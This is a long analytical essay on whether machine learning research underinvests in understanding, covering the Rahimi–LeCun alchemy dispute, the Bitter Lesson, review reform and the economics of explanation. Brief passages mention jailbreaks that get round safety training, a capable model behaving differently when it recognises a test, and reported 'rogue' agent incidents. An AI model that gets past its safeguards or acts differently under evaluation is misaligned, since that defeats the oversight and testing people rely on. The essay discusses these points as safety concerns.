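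NeurIPS and ICML have also opened tracks for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. The papers by Oh and Diaz-Rodriguez are examples from ICML 2026. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) used a language model to classify 191 submissions, partly by whether they made a claim that evidence could refute. Of the 96 ICML papers in the sample, 73 had been accepted, but that isn't an acceptance rate, because the sample includes only publicly accessible submissions. Position papers give critics of the field's priorities a place to publish, but they don't change how reviewers treat an ordinary paper that explains an old method and sets no record.

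The most direct attempt to reward understanding comes from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its program committee set out experimental rules for the next edition in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*. The committee is concerned that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

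## The dispute over whether research underinvests in understanding

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award at NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS, for an influential older paper. Rahimi argued in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong. Researchers still make most of the same arguments, now about far more powerful systems.

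### The alchemy speech

Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports that Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. Alchemists made real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, but they also thought they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi thought machine learning also mixed methods that worked with beliefs that nobody had properly tested. This worried him most in systems that affect health care and public debate, and he wanted those systems to rest on rigorous, verifiable knowledge.

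One of his examples was a tiny two-layer network with no nonlinear steps. Gradient descent made quick progress at first, then became very slow while still far from the solution. An older method that accounts for curvature solved the problem almost exactly. Gradient descent slowed because the largest curvature limits the learning rate. If the curvature is 100,000 times larger in the steepest direction than in the shallowest, halving the error in the shallowest direction takes about 35,000 steps even at the highest stable rate. An engineer who saw the loss level off might wrongly conclude that training had finished.

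In another example, training broke after someone changed the software's default rounding method. Rounding 2.7 to the nearest whole number gives 3, while rounding it toward zero gives 2. Software rounds much smaller digits, but it does so billions of times, and errors in the same direction can add up. Nagarakatte, who works on the correctness of mathematical software, has retold the story to show how hard such failures are to debug.

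Rahimi also complained that researchers credited batch normalization with reducing internal covariate shift, although they had neither a clear definition of the shift nor an experiment showing that reducing it helped. Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation experimentally the following year and found evidence against it.

In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they had used "alchemy" to describe a method that produces practical results, not as an insult. They thought that nobody wanted less understanding, and that the gap between practice and understanding had no single cause.

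In 2018, Rahimi, D. Sculley and colleagues proposed remedies. According to *Google AI Expert*, a news report on the proposals, these included ablations and basic sanity tests of an algorithm's results. The group noted that a leading translation system had worked better after other researchers removed most of its complexity. They also wanted researchers to report results separately for different kinds of data. Suppose a system goes from 810 to 846 correct answers on 900 common cases, and from 80 to 60 on 100 rare ones. Its overall score rises from 89.0% to 90.6%, but its accuracy on the rare cases falls by 20 points.

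These modest requests help establish whether a gain is real and which part causes it, but most do not explain how that part produces the gain.

Hutson (2018), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, distinguishes the alchemy problem from the "black box" problem of explaining how a particular AI reached its conclusions. The distinction weakens Rahimi's appeal to health care, because even a complete theory of why Adam trains language models better than SGD wouldn't tell a doctor why a model classified a particular scan as cancer.

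### LeCun's reply

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun argued that inventions have almost always come before the theories that explain them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and airplanes before aerodynamics. He suggested that this is because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. If engineers had to wait for a theory, theorists might never have a reason to develop it.

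LeCun's other historical argument was that researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite plenty of evidence that they worked. Their losses aren't bowl-shaped, so nobody could guarantee that training would succeed. He compared the switch to methods with proofs to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. His examples of those methods included random features, the subject of the paper for which Rahimi and Recht were receiving their award.

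This is a good argument against requiring a theory before using a method, but it is less clear how much the field lost by waiting. Nguyen attributes much of deep learning's later success to faster hardware and larger data sets, so more work on neural networks in the 1990s might have achieved much less than the same work would today.

Six hours after LeCun's post, Rahimi replied that the rigor he wanted was "simple experiments, simple theorems". He hadn't asked anyone to stop using methods that work. LeCun agreed that simple experiments and theorems were useful for teaching, but doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks existed, just as no general formula describes how three bodies move under each other's gravity. Later work on the edge of stability suggests that LeCun was too pessimistic, at least about experiments, since measuring one number during training was enough to show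 that the textbook account was wrong.

LeCun's history also doesn't show how much effort should go into theory. Thermodynamics came after the steam engine, but people still had to work to develop it. Simon and colleagues use the same history to argue for more theory, because thermodynamics went on to explain far more than engines, and aerodynamics led to better aircraft. The Wright brothers relied on experiments as well as trial and error to develop the first airplane. They distrusted the published figures for lift, so they built a small wind tunnel and took their own measurements. Their work was much closer to Rahimi's simple experiments than to a finished theory.

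LeCun also wanted better theory. He was helping to organize a workshop to interest mathematicians in deep learning. He told Rahimi to work on the problem instead of complaining that others didn't.

In a blog post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak defended studying the cases that are easiest to analyze. He agreed that a lack of theory shouldn't hold up useful algorithms. But he argued that when the aim is general understanding rather than the solution to one problem, it makes sense to start with those cases and work outward. How well this works depends on how much of what researchers learn from them applies elsewhere. The rules for transferring settings from small to large models came from studying infinitely wide networks and work on real ones, but many theorems about idealized networks have had no such use.

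Barak also compared machine learning to cryptography before it had a mathematical theory. In cryptography, past success can be a poor guide to future security, because an attacker looks for the one case that fails. Language models have a similar problem with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around their safety training, because a model that has withstood every jailbreak so far may fail on the next.

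### Scale in place of insight

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a different case in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a task into their programs, which helped at first, but that general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat programs built around human strategy, and something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

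Sutton's essay argues against relying on knowledge of the task, such as chess strategy or the structure of speech, though it can sound like an argument against trying to understand anything. Following his advice still requires some knowledge of how learning methods behave, because researchers have to work out which methods will benefit from more computing power. Small experiments can mislead them about this, as the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers showed.

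Nguyen argues that scale has reduced the need for explanation. Improving an AI system used to require a better algorithm, and designing one took considerable understanding. Now developers can often add data and computing power instead, and predict roughly how much the loss will fall. Benchmarks have a similar effect, because developers can use the same scores to judge a system and to improve it. Nguyen concludes that testing has become a substitute for understanding in AI. Medical researchers can't work this way, since they can't ethically try thousands of variations on patients.

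Nguyen's history partly supports LeCun. Early AI programs that followed explicit rules were easy to understand but failed outside narrow settings. Later statistical methods came with guarantees, but making the models larger didn't reliably improve them. Deep learning had less theory behind it and did much better. But Nguyen thinks the imbalance is specific to the current approach and may not last.

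Nguyen expects testing to be least adequate for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the values of their designers or of people generally. No number of tests can show that a model will never do something, although a few successes are enough to show that it can. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. At 10 million uses a day, that rate could still mean nearly 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests. Even then, the figure would hold only for situations like the tests, and a capable model might behave differently when it recognizes a test.

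That is a strong reason to want understanding, but it doesn't show that more research will provide it. Nguyen acknowledges that some networks may have no description short enough for a person to follow. Proving mathematically that a large model is safe is also hard, and requires an exact definition of "safe".

### Judging papers by what their ideas predict

Diaz-Rodriguez wants to change what reviewers look for. A paper would start with an idea about how a system works, usually developed in a simple setting. It would then state the idea's "signature", a pattern that should appear in a realistic model if the idea is right, and describe an experiment to detect that pattern. The result would matter even if it set no performance record.

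One of the paper's examples is a hypothetical study of how language models stay on topic. In a simplified model of attention, longer inputs pull the output more strongly toward the input's main topic. If large models work the same way, their output should resemble the prompt more closely as the prompt gets longer. The experiment would test three open language models on prompts of 10 to 200 tokens from 200 private documents, with an older kind of network without attention as a control. Diaz-Rodriguez expects that reviewers would ask for newer models, longer prompts and benchmark scores, and argues that none of these would reveal more about the mechanism.

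The example also shows how hard it is to choose a good signature. A longer prompt contains more information about its topic, so any model that predicts text well should stay closer to that topic, with or without attention. The older network might fail to show the trend only because it writes badly. A strong modern model without attention would be a better control. This is a problem with the example more than with the proposal, since Diaz-Rodriguez asks authors to rule out competing explanations.

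The paper answers several alternative views. One is that researchers can unconsciously adjust a small, targeted experiment until it supports their favorite idea, while benchmarks are harder to manipulate. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that explicit predictions and controls can make such experiments just as rigorous. That seems right if researchers commit to the prediction before seeing the results, but Diaz-Rodriguez also accepts rough patterns with some exceptions, which leaves room for wishful interpretation. The re-runs also showed that benchmarks aren't especially hard to manipulate.

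Another view is that benchmarks and large ablations, even if imperfect, are indispensable for coordinating a large field. Diaz-Rodriguez would keep them but wants researchers to connect them to a claim about how models behave. Diaz-Rodriguez also accepts that some theory is worth doing as mathematics, whether or not it explains current models.

The dispute about fairness is harder to settle. Demanding large experiments excludes researchers without much computing power, and Diaz-Rodriguez argues that this harms science as well as the people excluded. The alternative view is that governments and funders should deal with inequality, and that it shouldn't affect what counts as good evidence. Both sides have a point, because a small experiment can refute a claim about small models but can't show whether Muon's advantage persists at 70 billion weights.

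The last alternative is that machine learning is engineering, so its value lies in the systems it produces. LeCun said much the same in 2018, and worried that moving too much effort from new techniques to basic understanding would slow innovation. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that lasting progress in engineering also depends on understanding mechanisms. Recht thought the field needed both kinds of work, which is surely true, but funders would still have to decide how to divide money between them.

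### Objections to theory

Some people doubt that a theory of deep learning is possible, because capable researchers have looked for one for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that the large networks worth explaining are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that most major sciences took several decades to develop. These are reasons to keep trying, but they would apply almost as well to a research program that was going to fail. The successful predictions in the same paper are better evidence that a theory is possible.

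A related objection is that theorists can explain only very simple networks, while people want to understand large language models. Simon and colleagues answer that partial theories are already useful, and mention scaling rules, methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training data, and theoretically motivated optimizers such as Muon. Muon only partly supports their point, since Jordan's team settled many of its details by trial and error.

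Others object that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to explain what people care about, such as a model's goals or personality. Simon and colleagues compare their work to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behavior to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary. The comparison is reasonable, but it also implies that someone worried about a model's goals might do better to fund the study of its behavior first.

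The newest objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it, so people needn't work on the theory. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is useful now, that for some time breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, and that people need a theory they can follow if they are to oversee AI systems. The prediction about breakthroughs looked more plausible in April 2026 than it does after the summer's results in mathematics. The argument about oversight doesn't depend on who discovers the theory. But if AI systems will soon produce explanations cheaply, money may be better spent now on checking and teaching explanations than on finding them.

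### The argument from human agency

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, published an editorial in *Science* in June 2026 about three trends that they think are making AI harder to understand, which 刘 (2026) summarizes in *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*. AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems. They also communicate with each other in large groups, and may drift away from human language and reasoning. And they are learning a great deal about people, and may come to understand people better than people understand them.

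Horvitz and West worry that AI systems will increasingly give people the answers they expect, and that people will become less curious and skeptical as a result. They therefore think that, as well as monitoring what AI systems do, people need to see how the systems change their own goals and judgments, and to remain able and willing to question them. TechRadar notes that the two don't expect anyone to understand every line of code.

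The editorial is more worried in tone than some of Horvitz's earlier writing. *A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, June 2024) described the same gap, with capabilities emerging faster than understanding, as part of an exciting period for science.

Their argument supports research on understanding, but much of that research would differ from what Rahimi wanted. To find out whether a chatbot changes its users' goals, researchers would need to study the users, perhaps by comparing them with people who don't use it, and a theory of optimizers would help little. The trend toward AI that designs AI is more closely related to the alchemy dispute, because an automated search can improve a training recipe without producing an explanation.

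### Does missing explanation cause failures?

Researchers who don't know why a method works may not know when it will stop working. But a particular failure happened for lack of an explanation only if knowing the explanation beforehand would have led someone to act differently.

Understanding how a model works can sometimes help engineers prevent failures. If an engineer inspects an image classifier and finds that it recognizes cows by the grass around them, the engineer can predict that it will fail on cows on a beach, and can add suitable photographs to the training data. In other cases, ordinary checking is enough. The DeepSpeed bug that made supervised fine-tuning look worse than it was could have been found without a theory of deep learning, by comparing the software's gradient with a simple calculation.

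Explanations can also fail to prevent a problem. Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make a classifier mislabel it with high confidence. They have proposed several explanations, but still can't reliably prevent these errors.

Recent incidents with AI agents provide some evidence against the premise. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) reports that follow-up analyses traced "rogue" AI incidents more to poor oversight and engineering flaws than to mysterious new abilities. It recommends known security practices, such as running AI systems in isolated environments and monitoring them continuously. An editorial's summary is weak evidence, but the point is plausible, because isolating an agent can limit the damage it does even if nobody knows why it misbehaved.

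The same editorial recommends that the US Congress fund interpretability research. The two recommendations are compatible, because containment works only if its designers can anticipate what the system might do. Understanding is therefore likely to matter more for rare failures and unfamiliar situations than for the incidents reported so far. Nobody seems to have measured what share of serious failures having an explanation would have prevented.

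### Does it waste research effort?

Researchers have put a lot of work into new optimizers whose gains turned out to be small or nonexistent. Most of that waste came from badly tuned baselines and too few runs, so better comparisons would have prevented it even if nobody had learned why any of the optimizers worked.

A wrong explanation can waste effort too, so a convincing but untested one may be worse than none. For example, researchers who believed that batch normalization worked by reducing internal covariate shift had a reason to look for other ways to reduce it.

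Understanding can save effort when it helps researchers choose what to try. Suppose 3% of proposed changes to a training recipe help, and each test costs $1,000. Finding one useful change then costs about $33,000. An explanation that raised the success rate to 6% would halve that, saving about $17,000 per useful change. If the explanation cost $500,000 to find, it would pay for itself after 30 useful changes, or after just one if each test cost $1 million.

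These numbers are invented, but they show why the answer differs between small and large models. With small models, trying everything may well be more efficient. With large ones, researchers can run only a few tests, so the most useful thing to know is which results from small models will carry over. The rules for transferring settings provide this information and are the clearest example so far of theory saving research effort.

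### Do companies already have reason enough to pay for it?

Commercial pressure leaves some room for research into understanding. A company that spends $1 billion on training would save $50 million from an insight that cut the cost by 5%, so it has its own reason to look for one. Companies have paid for a good deal of this research. OpenAI published scaling laws in 2020 and DeepMind did in 2022, Yang and Hu worked on transferring settings while at Microsoft, and Anthropic employs a large interpretability team.

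Companies have less incentive to pay for understanding when the benefit comes late or goes to someone else. Suppose an explanation would cost $3 million to find and would save each of ten companies $1 million. It would be worth $10 million in total, but no company would spend $3 million to save $1 million. Safety research has the same problem on a larger scale, because a company bears only part of the loss if its system harms other people. It does bear some of that loss, through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, which may be why companies fund more safety research than one would expect from this argument alone.

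A company that learns why a model improved can get more of the benefit by keeping the explanation secret. This gives it a reason to fund the research, but other companies have to rediscover the explanation, and outsiders can't check it. The research may then be well funded but badly shared, and giving companies more money for it would not help much. Requiring companies to disclose certain findings might help, but it would also give them less reason to look for those findings.

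### Is understanding a shared good that publication rewards too little?

Universities and journals are supposed to solve this problem by rewarding researchers for knowledge that everyone can use. Simon and colleagues think conferences do this badly. They warn new researchers that reviewers tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity. They also advise against adding a small performance gain to a scientific paper just to make it seem relevant, and say their advice isn't designed to maximize short-term citations. They write from experience, but their own work would benefit from different standards, and the counts of published papers can't confirm their account.

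Some explanatory papers have also done well under the present system. Santurkar and colleagues' paper on batch normalization set no performance records but was among the most cited of its year. It had an unusual advantage because nearly everyone used the method it explained. A careful explanation of a method that few people use might go unread, though it may also be worth less.

A more basic difficulty with the argument is that new methods are shared goods too. Kingma and Ba published Adam and Jordan's team released Muon's code, so companies that had paid for neither could use both. That others benefit from an explanation therefore shows only that society may underinvest in AI research in general. To show that it underinvests in understanding in particular, one would have to argue that people who invent methods keep a larger share of the reward than people who explain them.

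Research probably underinvests in understanding, because improving performance earns more credit than explaining it. A benchmark score is available immediately and is credited to the method's inventor, and new methods tend to attract more citations than explanations do. An explanation often helps by persuading researchers not to try something, and nobody cites a paper for sparing them a failed experiment. But nobody has measured how large the difference in credit is.

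### The value of the next hour

A field underinvests in understanding if the next hour of research would do more good spent on explaining existing methods than on improving scores. This could be true even if work on scores has done more good per hour on average so far, and it could be false even if explanation has.

A field can underinvest in explanation even when explanation has produced less value per researcher. Suppose 90 researchers looking for better methods have produced 90 units of value, or 1 each, and 10 looking for explanations have produced 5, or half a unit each. If the 90 have started to duplicate each other's work, losing one of them might reduce their output by only 0.1 units. The field should then move someone to explanation if an eleventh person there would add 0.4.

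The same reasoning would support LeCun if the numbers were different. Explanations may be so hard to find that the eleventh person would add almost nothing. LeCun's list of inventions that came before their theories doesn't settle this, because it covers past successes, not what one more engineer or theorist would have added. Rahimi's examples don't settle it either, because they show that some ignorance is harmful but not how hard it would be to remove.

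A funder could collect some evidence on whether an additional hour of research would be better spent improving models or understanding why they improve, though this would be hard. It could choose at random among good proposals of both kinds and compare the results several years later. The comparison would have to include effects on other people's work, or it would miss most of the value of explanations. Several years is also a long time to wait in a field that changes every few months.

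A faster test would give several teams the same budget to improve a small model's training. Half the teams could spend all of it on trying changes, while the others would have to spend a fifth on experiments about why their best changes worked. The organizers would then apply each team's recipe to a much larger model that none of the teams had seen. If the second group's recipes held up better, that would be direct evidence that the field should do more work on explanation, at least for training recipes. If the first group's recipes did better, that would suggest that researchers who skip the explanation are using their time sensibly. The organizers would need enough teams to tell a real difference from luck, and training that many larger models would be expensive.

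Past research could also provide evidence, if someone counted the failures as well as the successes. Transferring settings from small to large models has probably repaid its cost many times over, but it is one success from a large body of theory, much of which engineers have never used. A fair estimate of the theory's value would include the cost of all that work, just as one for optimizer research would include the many optimizers that nobody adopted.
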